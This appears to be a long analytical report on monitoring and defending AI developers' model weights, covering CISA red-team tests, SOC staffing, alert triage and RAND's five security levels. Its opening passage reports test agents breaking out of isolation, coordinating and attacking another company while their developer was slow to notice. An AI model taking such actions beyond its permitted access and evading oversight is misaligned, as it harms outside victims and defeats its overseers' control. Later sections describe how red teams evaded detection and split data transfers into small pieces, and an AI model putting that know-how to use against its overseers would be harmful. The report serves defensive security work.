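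Hugging Face announced the attack within five days of its start. OpenAI established that its agents were responsible nine days after the attack began, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI learned of the Medicare case after between one and three months. Anthropic disclosed its earliest breach at least three months after it happened, though the company may have known about it for some time before that. September was the only time a developer stopped a run that was still under way, which may reflect closer monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face.

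The July delay is striking because the agents had been so active. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI was running the test in which this happened, so it was better placed to notice than an ordinary victim would be.

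A test environment should be one of the easier places to monitor, because its owner knows which machines a test involves and can raise an alarm when an agent contacts any other machine. Yet OpenAI did not promptly identify the activity in at least the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, whatever monitoring it had. The developer also needs a record that links each outside connection to a specific agent and test. Otherwise, when another company reports an attack, staff have to work out which of thousands of agents could have been responsible.

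Log retention also matters. With only 90 days of logs, a search that began on 30 July would have missed everything Anthropic's models did in April. A developer could at least record the outside addresses each agent contacted in a short list and keep that list for years.

These incidents are imperfect evidence about spies. The agents started inside the developer's systems, on computers the developer had given them, whereas a foreign intelligence service first has to break in or recruit an insider. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them do better on a test of hacking skills, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). They weren't trying to copy weights while staying hidden for a year, as a spy might. A developer can also read its agents' instructions and much of their reasoning afterwards,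 a record it wouldn't have for a spy.

Some of these differences should make agents easier to catch than spies, so a company that takes nine days to recognise that hundreds of its own agents are attacking another firm has little reason to expect that it would notice one patient intruder sooner. But the incidents show weak monitoring of tests, and a developer may monitor its weights much more closely. They provide little evidence about the systems that store the weights unless those systems share networks or accounts with the test environment. If they do, an intruder could take over an agent's account and look for a way from the test environment to the weights.

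### What AI can do for the defenders

Defenders can use AI models to triage alarms. A model reads each alarm with the related logs, dismisses any alarm that has an innocent explanation and passes the rest to an analyst. The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 false alarms and one genuine alarm a day, at five minutes each. It assumes that the model never dismisses the genuine one.

| False alarms the model dismisses | Alarms left for analysts each day | Time to check them | Share that are genuine |
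|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 83 hours | 0.1% |
| 90% | 101 | 8.4 hours | 1% |
| 99% | 11 | 55 minutes | 9% |
| 99.9% | 2 | 10 minutes | 50% |

Even a model that dismisses 90 per cent of false alarms would reduce the work of ten or eleven people to that of one. It would have to dismiss 99.9 per cent before half of the remaining alarms were genuine, and Axelsson thought most operators would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

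The assumption that the model never dismisses a genuine alarm is also optimistic. The quickest way to dismiss many false alarms is to discard whatever looks like an administrator's work, as Volt Typhoon's activity did. The model may therefore miss the same intrusions that people do. A red team could measure this by mixing traces of simulated attacks into a day's real alarms and counting how many of those traces the model dismisses.

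Much of the public case for AI triage rests on single investigations and plans. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the GTG-1002 investigation. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help investigate and contain the July attack, after having difficulty with several leading models hosted by their developers. This was probably because hosted models often refuse requests involving attack code, even from investigators. GLM 5.2's weights are public, so a company can run it on its own computers without sending evidence to an outsider. Developers might sensibly choose and test such a model before they need one.

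CyberScoop reports that the FBI's cyber strategy includes AI tools to sort large datasets and prioritise which victims to notify. In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, cites his company's finding that two thirds of security operations centres lose a full day each week combining data from separate tools. AI could help with that problem, but neither example shows what share of false alarms AI dismisses or what share of genuine ones it wrongly dismisses, and a developer would need both figures.

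The attackers' speed is better documented. Microsoft described an agent that went from searching public code for secrets to taking data from a cloud password vault in five minutes. Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. In several intrusions, Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. By contrast, even in its successful detection of Storm-0558, the State Department took a day to contact Microsoft after noticing unusual activity. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage describes a different kind of intrusion, which still occurs.

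Faster triage solves only part of this problem. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, noted that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a system offline can still take an hour. He favours removing unneeded services, connections and long-lived credentials so that attackers have less to reach. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who is authorised to contain an attack.

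A developer could have software automatically block outgoing transfers from the systems that store weights for ten minutes after each alarm, while someone checks it. In the earlier example, the detector raised about one false alarm a day on these systems, so false alarms would block transfers for about ten minutes a day. This would have little effect on a system that sends out weights only occasionally. The same response would make a customer service with hundreds of false alarms unusable, and intruders could set off alarms on purpose to cause disruption.

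Meyers says defenders can detect attacks like Vapor Panda's if they have enough visibility and monitor around the clock, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. CrowdStrike sells both, but arithmetic supports the case for round-the-clock monitoring. A team that works from nine to five on weekdays is present for 40 of the week's 168 hours. A three-hour intrusion that began at a random time would have a two-in-three chance of starting and finishing while nobody was at work.

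## CISA's covert tests and how a security operations centre is organised

A security operations centre can have good logs, good sensors and round-the-clock staff, and still miss an intruder. CISA's red teams have tested this by breaking into organisations and recording how the defenders responded. CISA published the results of five such tests between 2023 and 2026, and in at least three of them, sensors raised alerts that nobody acted on.

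### What the team does

The State Department's discovery of Storm-0558 in 2023 illustrates most of the jobs in a security operations centre. Collection means gathering telemetry where analysts can search it, as State had done with the log of mailbox access. Detection engineering means writing and adjusting the rules that raise alerts, such as State's "Big Yellow Taxi". Triage means deciding which alerts to investigate, as State's analysts did with the alerts from that rule. Incident response means finding out what an intruder has reached and removing them, which State could do only with Microsoft's help.

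Two other jobs, hunting and threat intelligence, don't start with an alert. Threat intelligence is research on hacking groups and their methods. The engineers use it to decide what rules to write, and the hunters use it to decide what to look for.

Many centres divide this work into tiers. Junior analysts triage alerts and pass the difficult ones to senior colleagues, while other people write the detection rules. Tiers make hiring easier and keep experts free for serious cases. But the analyst who dismisses the same false alarm every night often can't change the rule that causes it, and the least experienced staff decide which alerts anyone else sees. State-level intruders who use ordinary administration tools tend to trigger alerts that look routine, which a busy junior analyst is likely to close.

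In a mixed team, the same people triage alerts, write detection rules and hunt for intruders, so they have both a reason and the ability to fix a bad rule. People who can do all three are harder to find and cost more. A developer could reasonably use a tiered team for its office network and a small mixed team for the systems that store weights, where alerts should be few and each one matters more.

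### Five people for one seat

Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes just over five people. A week has 168 hours, and someone on a 40-hour contract who spends nine weeks a year on holidays, illness and training works an average of about 33 hours a week. Covering nights and weekends, which make up 128 of the 168 hours, takes nearly four of those five people. If the developer wants two analysts on duty, so that one can investigate while the other keeps watching, it needs about ten people. None of them would have much time for detection engineering or hunting.

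IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* cites a report by ExtraHop, a security vendor, that found analysts spend 68 per cent of their day on triage and gathering data by hand. At that rate, a seat staffed around the clock by five people leaves about 54 hours a week between them for all other work. ExtraHop has an interest in making the problem look large, but even half that burden would take up about a third of the team's time.

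Outsourcing reduces the cost because one analyst at a monitoring company can watch several customers' networks at night. If four customers share an analyst position, each pays for about one person to cover nights and weekends instead of four. But the outside analyst knows less about what is normal for each customer and may not know whom to call. The monitoring company can also read the AI developer's logs and perhaps disconnect the developer's machines, which gives an intelligence service another set of employees to recruit and another company to hack.

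A hybrid arrangement could limit that risk. The monitoring company would cover the office network at night, while the developer's own staff monitored the systems that store the weights. In the earlier example, those systems produced only one false alarm a day, so an employee on call, combined with an automatic block on outgoing transfers, might be enough at night.

Any division of work has to be explicit. At one federal agency CISA tested, defenders did not monitor lookups of internet addresses because they believed their parent organisation was doing it.

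### Five organisations under test

CISA may test federal agencies without warning, and it tests other organisations at their request. A few people in the organisation, called trusted agents, know about the test, but the defenders usually don't. When defenders find something suspicious, they can ask whether it belongs to the red team, and these questions give CISA a record of what they have noticed.

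CISA has described three of the tests in detail. CISA (2023) covers a critical infrastructure organisation, a July 2024 advisory covers a federal agency tested under a programme called SILENTSHIELD, and *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from November 2024, covers another critical infrastructure organisation. In August 2026 CISA published a comparison of two further organisations, which Starks (2026) summarised in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*.

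| Organisation | Length of test | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, tested in 2022 | Three months | Nothing that they reported during the covert phase |
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | About eight months, of which five were covert | Fragments, which never reached the security operations centre as a whole |
| Critical infrastructure, published in November 2024 | About three months | Much of the activity on Linux machines, after a tip from CISA; little on Windows machines |
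| Government services, published in August 2026 | Not reported | Nothing that they acted on effectively |
| Water utility, published in August 2026 | Not reported | The first break-in, within minutes, and a later stage |

Five tests are too few to estimate how often defenders fail, and the sample is unusual. The tests are more useful as evidence of why detection fails. Organisations that ask for a test probably take security more seriously than most. But CISA rarely publishes the results and may choose the most instructive cases, which would favour failures.

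The 2022 test also shows that good prevention is weak evidence of good detection. The organisation ran regular tests of its own. CISA's team found no easily exploitable service among more than three million internet addresses, could not crack any of the 610 service-account passwords it had obtained in scrambled form, and failed to get past a second login check on one of its two main targets. Yet the team moved between several sites without the defenders reporting anything. An AI developer that has passed many tests of its preventive controls may still not know whether its defenders would notice an intruder.

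In all three detailed tests, the team gained access to many machines through the software that administrators use to manage them. An intruder who controls a management server can use it to install programs on thousands of computers. CISA advises extra restrictions and monitoring for these systems, and the software that configures a training cluster deserves the same treatment.

### Thirteen actions meant to attract attention

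After the covert phase of the 2022 test, the red team stopped hiding and took 13 actions intended to provoke a response. It took essentially the same 13 actions in the test published in November 2024, so the two sets of responses can be compared.

| Action | Reaction in the 2022 test | Reaction in the test published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the internal network | None | No report of noticing the scan |
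| List all accounts and computers | Process stopped; computer isolated and examined | Tool identified; one of the team's outside connections blocked for a time |
| Send out 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data | None | First attempt probably blocked; second succeeded; connection cut hours later |
| Connect a workstation to an outside machine without encryption | None | Connection blocked, but the workstation apparently not identified |
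| Lock several administrators out of their accounts | None | Accounts reopened automatically; no response from staff |
| Create an administrator account on a workstation and another on a server (two actions) | None | Software removed the accounts' privileges; no alert |
| Create an account that controls the whole Windows network | None | None at first, because the alert was off |
| Use administrators' accounts to run programs on other machines (two actions) | None | None |
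| Connect a domain controller to an outside machine | None | None |
| Put a well-known malicious file on a domain controller | Antivirus software removed it | Endpoint software removed it |
| Run simulated ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it |

In the 2022 test, ten of the 13 actions brought no reaction. CISA wrote in its summary that the organisation had not detected the team even when the team tried to provoke a response, although its table lists three reactions. One of those was automatic and another came from ordinary users, so the security staff may have noticed only one of the 13 actions themselves.

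The other organisation did better, but its defenders already knew that someone had broken in, and CISA could not see everything they did in response. Several of the reactions were also automatic. Software removed the new accounts' privileges, and no one asked who had created them. Someone should have followed up, because an intruder who loses one account or tool can try another. CISA thinks blocking a well-known malicious file on a domain controller should start an urgent investigation.

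The transfer of mock data is the part of these tests that most resembles a theft of weights. In the test published in 2024, the organisation probably blocked a transfer of 1 gigabyte, then let the same data out in pieces of 100 megabytes. A limit on the size of each transfer is therefore not much use without a limit on the total amount transferred.

The test at the federal agency accidentally included a similar experiment. A fault in one of the red team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in a single afternoon, and the agency's software did not flag it as unusual. At 8 gigabytes a day, a terabyte of weights would take 125 days to send, which is less than the five months the team spent there in secret. The agency might have noticed if the traffic had continued every day, and a developer's weight-storage systems should carry much less traffic than an agency's office network. But a careful thief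 would not need to risk sending as much as 8 gigabytes in an afternoon.

### What a tip from CISA changed

In the test published in November 2024, the team got in through a hidden program on a web server, probably left behind by an earlier security tester. CISA reported this serious weakness straight away, as it would for any organisation, and the defenders started hunting for intruders. They found much of the team's activity on Linux machines and, over several weeks, reduced the team's access to four computers.

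This was good work, and it shows how much a centre can find once it has a reason to look, but state-level intruders don't send such notices. The defenders had also taken the website off the internet but left the server running. They declared an incident only a week later, when they realised the team had used the server to reach the internal network.

The defenders made their best detection by comparing the use of an administrator's key with a baseline of its normal use. The key was being used at unusual times and for unusual durations, which exposed the team on a server that managed many others. The defenders did not look for unusual account use on the Windows machines, and they missed most of what the team did there.

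CISA blamed too much reliance on endpoint sensors, which detected only a few of its team's programs. A group of old machines had no sensors, and CISA's team stayed on them for months. One sensor stopped the first phishing attempt, but nobody read the alert. Management shared the responsibility. It had accepted the risk of running outdated software despite the security team's warning, and a protective filter added later recorded attacks but did not block them.

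The trusted agents eventually told the defenders to watch the red team without blocking it, so that the test could continue. The team's later successes therefore show what the defenders failed to detect, but not whether they would have stopped the team if allowed to.

### Five months inside a federal agency

The SILENTSHIELD team broke into two separate parts of a large agency's network in early 2023 and then reached a partner organisation. After five months, the defenders had not asked CISA about any suspicious activity and did not appear to be investigating, so the team told them about the intrusion.

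Several people at the agency had already seen signs of the intrusion. Endpoint sensors had quarantined some of the team's tools, including the first phishing program, but staff did not always read these alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators had spent weeks looking into strange network activity without the security operations centre knowing. The agency's forensic specialists had written a report on one of the original break-ins, but it covered only the vulnerable servers and left out the administrators' findings.

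As with Google's records about Linwei Ding, several groups each held part of the evidence and did not combine it, but in this case they were all technical staff working on the same network. A shared list of open investigations that any administrator could add to in a minute might have been enough to connect the evidence.

The centre also lacked control over its own tools. Different IT groups managed different parts of the monitoring, so analysts could not quickly change a detection rule. The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days and moved other important data to cold storage before anyone had analysed it. It also collected a lot of useless data, which slowed investigations.

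Meanwhile, the red team was watching the defenders. When it saw administrators searching for its files, it reinstalled its access elsewhere. Staff discussed investigations through accounts on the network that the team had taken over, and they collected evidence on compromised machines, where an intruder could have altered it. Analysts also trusted file dates that the team had changed, so they misjudged when the break-in had happened.

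CISA recommends discussing a suspected intrusion on a separate system. For a developer, this could mean a few laptops and accounts, set up in advance, that share no login system with the rest of the company. This costs little, and Midnight Blizzard's interest in the email of Microsoft's security staff suggests that real intruders also look for defenders' discussions of an intrusion.

In the last three months of the test, CISA worked with the agency's staff and met them every week. It did not tell them which machines or files to look for, so that they would learn to recognise an intruder's behaviour. Much of the improvement in this period required no new sensors. Response times improved, and new rules uncovered activity that the defenders had previously missed. The agency also removed more than 30 per cent of its Windows service accounts after deciding they were unnecessary.

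### One attack on two organisations

The 2026 comparison comes closest to a controlled experiment, because CISA tested a government-services organisation and a water utility at the same time, using nearly identical methods (WaterISAC, *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, 2026).

At the government-services organisation, the red team got into the email of the security operations centre's staff. Starks reports that the team could see staff receiving low- and medium-severity alerts about its activity and not responding. There were also thousands of false alarms, some ranked as more severe than the real alerts. An analyst who worked through the alerts in order of severity would have reached the intruders late, if at all.

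In one case, the centre closed a genuine alert as false because nobody could work out who owned the server, according to IT Pro. An up-to-date list of machines and their owners would have prevented this, and a developer needs the same list to measure its monitoring coverage. breached.company (2026), a less established source, adds that analysts had limited authority to escalate alerts and had to switch between tools that did not share information.

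At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. The security operations centre isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. CISA's team tried again with help from the utility's IT contacts but failed, so the trusted agents gave the team a computer with the access it would have had if the attack had gone unnoticed.

The team then took full control of the utility's Windows network and got into its cloud systems (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). The defenders detected the team again on a machine at the edge of the network that runs the industrial equipment, and isolated that machine too.

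This second stage matters more for model weights than the quick success at the start. The centre was very good at catching phishing on computers with sensors, but the BRICKSTORM intruders often began on appliances that had none. Such an intruder would start roughly where the trusted agents placed the red team, inside the network and past the defence that had worked best.

Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig told IT Pro that the difference between the two centres "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". She credits the utility's knowledge of normal behaviour and its approach to triage. Both organisations' sensors raised alerts, so she is probably right that a lack of sensors did not decide the first stage. But the organisations may also have differed in size, staffing and the number of alerts they received, and two cases are too few to show which differences mattered.

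Both underestimated the risks of their cloud systems, set no conditions on when and where programs' accounts could log in to them, and had no process for cancelling stolen login tokens. A developer that discovers a theft in progress needs to be able to cancel tokens within minutes, because changing a password may not end a session that is already open.

### Who may disconnect a machine

The utility's analysts isolated one computer within two minutes, so they presumably did not have to ask a manager first. The federal agency had no process for taking affected servers offline without disrupting its work. In the test published in 2024, the defenders would have had to shut down a server that hundreds of other systems depended on.

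A simple calculation helps to decide how much authority an analyst should have. If isolating a machine costs C and a successful intrusion would cost H, then isolating it is worthwhile when the probability of a real intrusion, p, satisfies

p > C / H

Suppose that isolating a machine stops an intrusion, that disconnecting an employee's laptop for an hour costs $100, and that an intrusion would cost $1 million. Isolating the laptop then makes sense if the probability of an intrusion is above 1 in 10,000. If pausing a training cluster for an hour costs $50,000 and losing the weights would cost $100 million, the threshold is 1 in 2,000. These figures are invented, but the threshold stays low for any plausible figures. In the earlier example, about half of all alarms on the systems that store the weights were genuine, which is far above either threshold.

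People tend to demand much more certainty than this. An analyst who stops a training run by mistake will have to explain it the next morning, while one who waits for more evidence will rarely face criticism. A developer can correct this by writing down the threshold and promising not to punish reasonable mistakes. Otherwise the analyst on duty at night will probably wake a manager, who knows less about the alarm and has the same reason to wait.

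Waiting to isolate a compromised machine can be sensible when intruders are reading email, but it is riskier when they could steal model weights, because a developer cannot recall weights once they have left. There is still a serious argument for waiting, because isolating one machine alerts the intruders, who may move to others that the defenders haven't found, as the red team did at the federal agency. Watching them for a few days could reveal all of their access.

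Cutting a cluster's outside connections prevents data from leaving but lets a training run continue if its data is already inside, so the developer may not have to stop all work. An analyst could be allowed to disconnect the cluster immediately, while only a senior person could shut it down. The team should rehearse disconnecting it, since they may discover on the first attempt that the cluster needs an outside service to keep running.

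### From coverage maps to replayed attacks

An ATT&CK coverage map colours in each technique that a rule or product is meant to detect, which helps in finding techniques that nobody has considered. But a coloured square usually means only that a rule exists. Detection also depends on several other things, each of which failed at least once in CISA's tests.

| What has to work | How it failed in a test |
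|---|---|
| The machine produces telemetry | Old machines without sensors hid the red team for months |
| The rule recognises the technique | Rules at the federal agency looked for particular tools and missed others that did the same thing |
| The rule is active | The alert for new accounts with control of the Windows network was off |
| Someone reads the alert | Staff at three organisations left alerts unread or unanswered |
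| The reader takes it seriously | Analysts closed a genuine alert because they could not find the server's owner |

If each of these five conditions holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of detection is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If analysts read only one alert in five and the other four conditions stay at 90 per cent, the chance falls to 13 per cent, but the map looks the same.

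A count of techniques also doesn't show how many versions of each one exist. When the federal agency's defenders found one of the red team's programs, they wrote a rule that caught several similar ones but none of the team's six other sets of remote-control tools. A map would show that type of activity as covered, even though the rule detected only one of the seven toolsets.

Replaying an attack tests every condition at once. A red team uses the technique on the real network, and the developer records whether an alert appeared, who read it and how long they took to act. In the test published in 2024, the team created an account with control of the whole Windows network and no alert appeared. The organisation had a suitable alert but had disabled it, a mistake it might not have found by studying its map. After staff switched the alert on, the team repeated the action and the alert appeared.

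One success proves little, however. If a centre detects all of n replays, the lowest detection rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is the number r for which

rⁿ = 0.05

Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74 per cent. To show a rate of at least 95 per cent, the centre would need 59 detections in a row. A team can automate 59 replays of a simple technique, but replaying one version would only show that the centre detects that version. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching their own red team, and CISA's team avoided nearly all of their detection rules by working differently. Tests would be better if they varied the tools, machines, accounts and times of day, and if outside testers occasionally ran them.

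For model weights, the most informative replay is a mock theft. A red team could store a file of random numbers as large as the real weights and try to copy it out of the network, including through the backup system and by copying a disk. The main result would be how much data had left before someone stopped the transfer. A team that detected every attempt would still have failed if its analysts always responded after the whole file had left.

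Frequent tests may lead analysts to assume that any strange activity is another test. They should treat every alarm as real until a trusted agent confirms that the red team caused it, because sometimes it will have another cause. During the collaborative months at the federal agency, CISA's team checked suspicious events against its own activity, partly because any that did not match could have come from a real intruder.

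## RAND's five security levels and the monitoring each requires

The monitoring a developer needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND's 2024 study describes five kinds of attacker and lists the security measures that might stop each. The monitoring grows from a single access log at security level 1 (SL1) to a check on every communication with the weights at SL4. SL5 relies mainly on cutting the weights off from other networks, and the study's experts disagreed about whether even that would stop a determined state.

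### Attackers with $1,000 and attackers with $1 billion

The levels are a proposal based mostly on expert opinion. RAND interviewed about 30 people (its text gives both 31 and 32). Fourteen worked at AI companies, six worked in national security, and the rest were security specialists and independent AI experts. With their help, RAND sorted attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them.

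| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Level that should stop most attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, for weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
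| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders are in OC3 because they start with access, even though they have far less money than a crime syndicate. State-level intruders appear in both the OC4 and OC5 rows. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer that wants protection from states therefore has to guess how badly a state wants its model.

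The study's 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. Experts scored each attack for each type of attacker, from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). Bribing or persuading an employee scored 4 for the most capable criminal groups and 5 for the top states. One reason is that recruiters can hide whom they work for and pretend to serve a cause the employee already supports. Getting a trained agent hired scored 1 for criminals, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

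RAND used these scores to help decide which measures belong at each level. A defence against an attack is generally introduced at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack. This rule can leave out attacks that are unlikely but still possible. An attacker who tried five such routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, would have a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. However, the scores assume that the victim has only SL1 security, so the attacker's chances should be lower against a better-defended company.

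The scores are also rough, because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks and RAND combined their answers by judgement rather than averaging them. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their opinions varied widely on spies, break-ins and compromised suppliers, which matter most in defending against states. RAND presents the levels as guidelines, not as requirements or part of a compliance regime.

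### What each level adds

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table shows the main additions to monitoring and to the security team at each level. The security team handles all of a company's security work, including its security operations centre.

| Level | Monitoring | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when | Possibly one person |
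| SL2 | Logs that nobody can edit; controls on copies of the weights, or regular searches for them | Qualified responders on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Manual review of samples; automatic detection of unusual activity; comparison of software with a known-good copy; decoys | 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger |
| SL4 | Logs protected by hardware; every communication matched to a known use; a delay on changes to weight-access code; repeated attempts to get data out | About 100 people or more |
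| SL5 | No new measures listed under monitoring, but supervised access and frequent inspections | No new figure |

An SL1 log would record which account a thief had used, but SL1 doesn't require anyone to read the log until something else reveals a breach. This level of monitoring may be enough against amateur attackers.

At SL2, the log also covers code that can reach the weights and changes to security settings. Nobody can edit the records, so an intruder can't delete them afterwards the way Volt Typhoon deleted some of its victims' logs. But SL2 doesn't require the company to track every copy on its internal network, as long as it either prevents copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. A search can easily miss a short-lived copy. The BRICKSTORM intruders deleted a cloned server after 28 minutes, and a weekly search would have had about a 1 in 360 chance of running during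 that time.

SL2 also requires responders, either employees or an outside firm, to be on call at all hours. This is a weaker requirement than having an analyst watch alerts all night, because someone on call can be asleep until they are contacted. SL2 omits insiders from its list of threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

### Samples and known-good copies at SL3

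SL3 is the first level at which people must regularly look for theft. Software checks for signs such as a jump in outgoing data, unusually long connections or large amounts of model output that isn't readable text. It also adds up activity across each user's sessions and across all users, since a thief could divide the work among many small sessions or false accounts.

Analysts also review a sample of the traffic to and from the weights. Suppose they check a random 5 per cent of the 1,000 daily sessions in the earlier example, which would take about four hours at five minutes each. An intruder who used one session a day for 30 days would have a 79 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, but one who needed only a single session would have a 5 per cent chance. If analysts recognised one in five of the malicious sessions they saw, the chances of catching these intruders would fall to 26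 per cent and 1 per cent. Random checks are so much better at catching slow thefts than fast ones. RAND also suggests choosing sessions intelligently, and it would be sensible to start with the largest transfers.

The known-good copy, or "gold image", contains all the software that protects the weights. The company stores it where nobody can change it and frequently compares it with the software in use. A difference may mean that an intruder has changed something or that an employee has weakened security by mistake. The comparison could well expose a backdoor like BRICKSTORM if it included the servers that manage virtual machines. It would do much less against Volt Typhoon, which rarely used malware. It could miss a backdoor like the one in SolarWinds' software, which arrived in a genuine update and so would have gone into the known-good copy too.

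SL3 also reduces the number of people to monitor. It allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights under a limit on output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Everyone with access goes through extensive screening every six months.

A security team of five per cent of staff is 24 people at a company of 480 and 200 at a company of 4,000. The larger team is already well above the 100 or so people at SL4, so for large developers SL4 mainly adds experience. It requires at least ten people who have dealt directly with capable state groups, including experience in both attack and defence, compared with one such person at SL3.

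### Decoys that an intruder might believe

RAND also lists decoys, often called honeypots, among its SL3 measures. Its example is a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when anyone opens it. Most employees don't know which decoys exist, so decoys can catch insiders as well as hackers.

RAND notes that many experts think decoys are ineffective, but doesn't give their reasons. One likely reason is that a careful intruder can tell the decoy from the real file. Servers load the real weights many times a day and nobody loads the decoys, so an intruder who reads the logs first, as Volt Typhoon did, could find the real copy without touching a decoy. Decoys work better against an intruder who opens a file at random. On a network with one real copy and four decoys, that intruder would hit a decoy 80 per cent of the time.

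SL4 calls for high-quality decoys under heavy monitoring. A developer could make its decoys more convincing by having a dedicated account load them on a realistic schedule, and could raise an alarm if any other account loads them.

### Every communication accounted for at SL4

At SL3, software raises an alarm when activity looks unusual. At SL4, it raises one whenever a communication with the weights doesn't match a small set of well-understood uses. Analysts then investigate and either add the activity to the permitted set or treat it as a breach.

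This approach can reduce false alarms over time, because a legitimate new task should trigger an alarm only until somebody approves it. But if an analyst mistakes a thief's first small transfer for a new backup job and approves it, the software will ignore the later ones. A developer could require a second person to approve each new task and make approvals expire after a few months. An intruder who stays within the permitted uses will still trigger no alarm, so those uses have to be narrow enough that nobody can steal the weights through them.

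RAND suggests that a company could apply the same approach to other records, such as the programs running on its computers. But it concedes that covering all of the company's resources may not be feasible, so the company would have to set priorities. RAND therefore doesn't assume complete monitoring, even at a level designed to stop leading state groups. The systems on a path to the weights should come first, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 machines.

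SL4 makes monitoring easier by leaving less to monitor. Computers with sensitive access run simplified operating systems, which produce fewer odd events for analysts to investigate. The weights sit on separate equipment with a few specially designed connections to the outside.

The monitoring logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network. An intruder who takes over a server could still send false records from then on, but couldn't change the earlier ones.

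Intruders who control several employees' computers could propose a malicious change to the code that handles access to the weights, approve it from a second account and deploy it overnight. RAND also recommends at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that more people have a chance to see the change and block it. It would be better to count only working hours, because a 24-hour delay that starts on Friday evening would end on Saturday, when most employees are at home.

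SL4 also requires regular attempts to get data out of the protected area. Software inside it keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside machine, while people search for more creative routes. The software can quickly reveal a connection that someone opened by mistake, but it can't show that no route exists, because it tries only the routes its programmers thought of.

### Isolation at SL5

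For SL5, RAND says a developer can store the weights either on a network with no connection to the outside world or inside tamper-resistant devices that can run and adjust the model but can't release the weights. Customers need answers from the model over the internet, so the researchers expected commercial services to use these devices. In 2024 they knew of no working device of this kind, and they wrote that SL5 was not yet possible.

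People still have to watch the isolated network. Nobody may work on it alone, and staff inspect the equipment frequently, perhaps every week, for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables. Several people must approve any removal of data. Isolation greatly simplifies the remaining monitoring, because almost any unexpected connection to the outside is an emergency. But anyone or anything that crosses the boundary matters more, including new chips, software updates and the inspectors.

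The monitoring measures at all five levels set no period for keeping logs and no time limit for detecting a theft, although some of the government standards that RAND refers to may have their own retention rules. A developer could have every type of monitoring in the table and still delete its logs after 90 days, which Mandiant considers too soon.

### Two, four and eight layers

SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. A layer is independent if it should still protect the weights after an intruder has completely defeated all the others. Testers examine each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the system. The extra layers guard against flaws that only the attacker knows about, which capable states find regularly.

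RAND doesn't give a probability of failure, but a simple calculation shows why the number of layers matters. If each layer fails with probability q, and the failures are independent, the chance that all n layers fail is qⁿ. Now add a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator's password, that defeats every layer at once with probability s. The chance of total failure becomes

P = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

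The table uses q = 0.2 and compares no shared cause with one at 1 per cent.

| Layers | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two (SL3) | 4% | 5% |
| Four (SL4) | 0.16% | 1.2% |
| Eight (SL5) | 0.00026% | 1.0% |

If the layers fail independently, going from four to eight makes total failure about 600 times less likely. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that a shared cause makes every layer fail at once, the four extra layers reduce the risk of total failure only from 1.2 to 1.0 per cent. Reducing the chance of the shared cause to 0.1 per cent would lower the risk much further, to 0.26 per cent with only four layers.

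Security layers often share causes of failure. They may use the same login system, run on the same virtualisation software or come from the same supplier. The same security team also maintains them all, so one member recruited by an attacker could weaken several. Safety engineers in the chemical industry use similar calculations, and they count a safeguard as a layer only if it is independent of the others and somebody can check that it works. A developer could check for independence by listing, for each pair of layers, every account, supplier and person that both depend on.

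Some monitoring doesn't count as a separate layer under this test. An endpoint sensor runs on the computer it monitors, so an intruder with full control of that computer may be able to stop the sensor from detecting them. Records from a neighbouring network device are more independent, as long as a different account controls the device. A log that nobody reads until the next morning wouldn't count as a layer against a theft that takes an hour.

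### Whether anyone can stop a top-priority operation

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, including the most capable states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures were those that would harm productivity and working culture the most.

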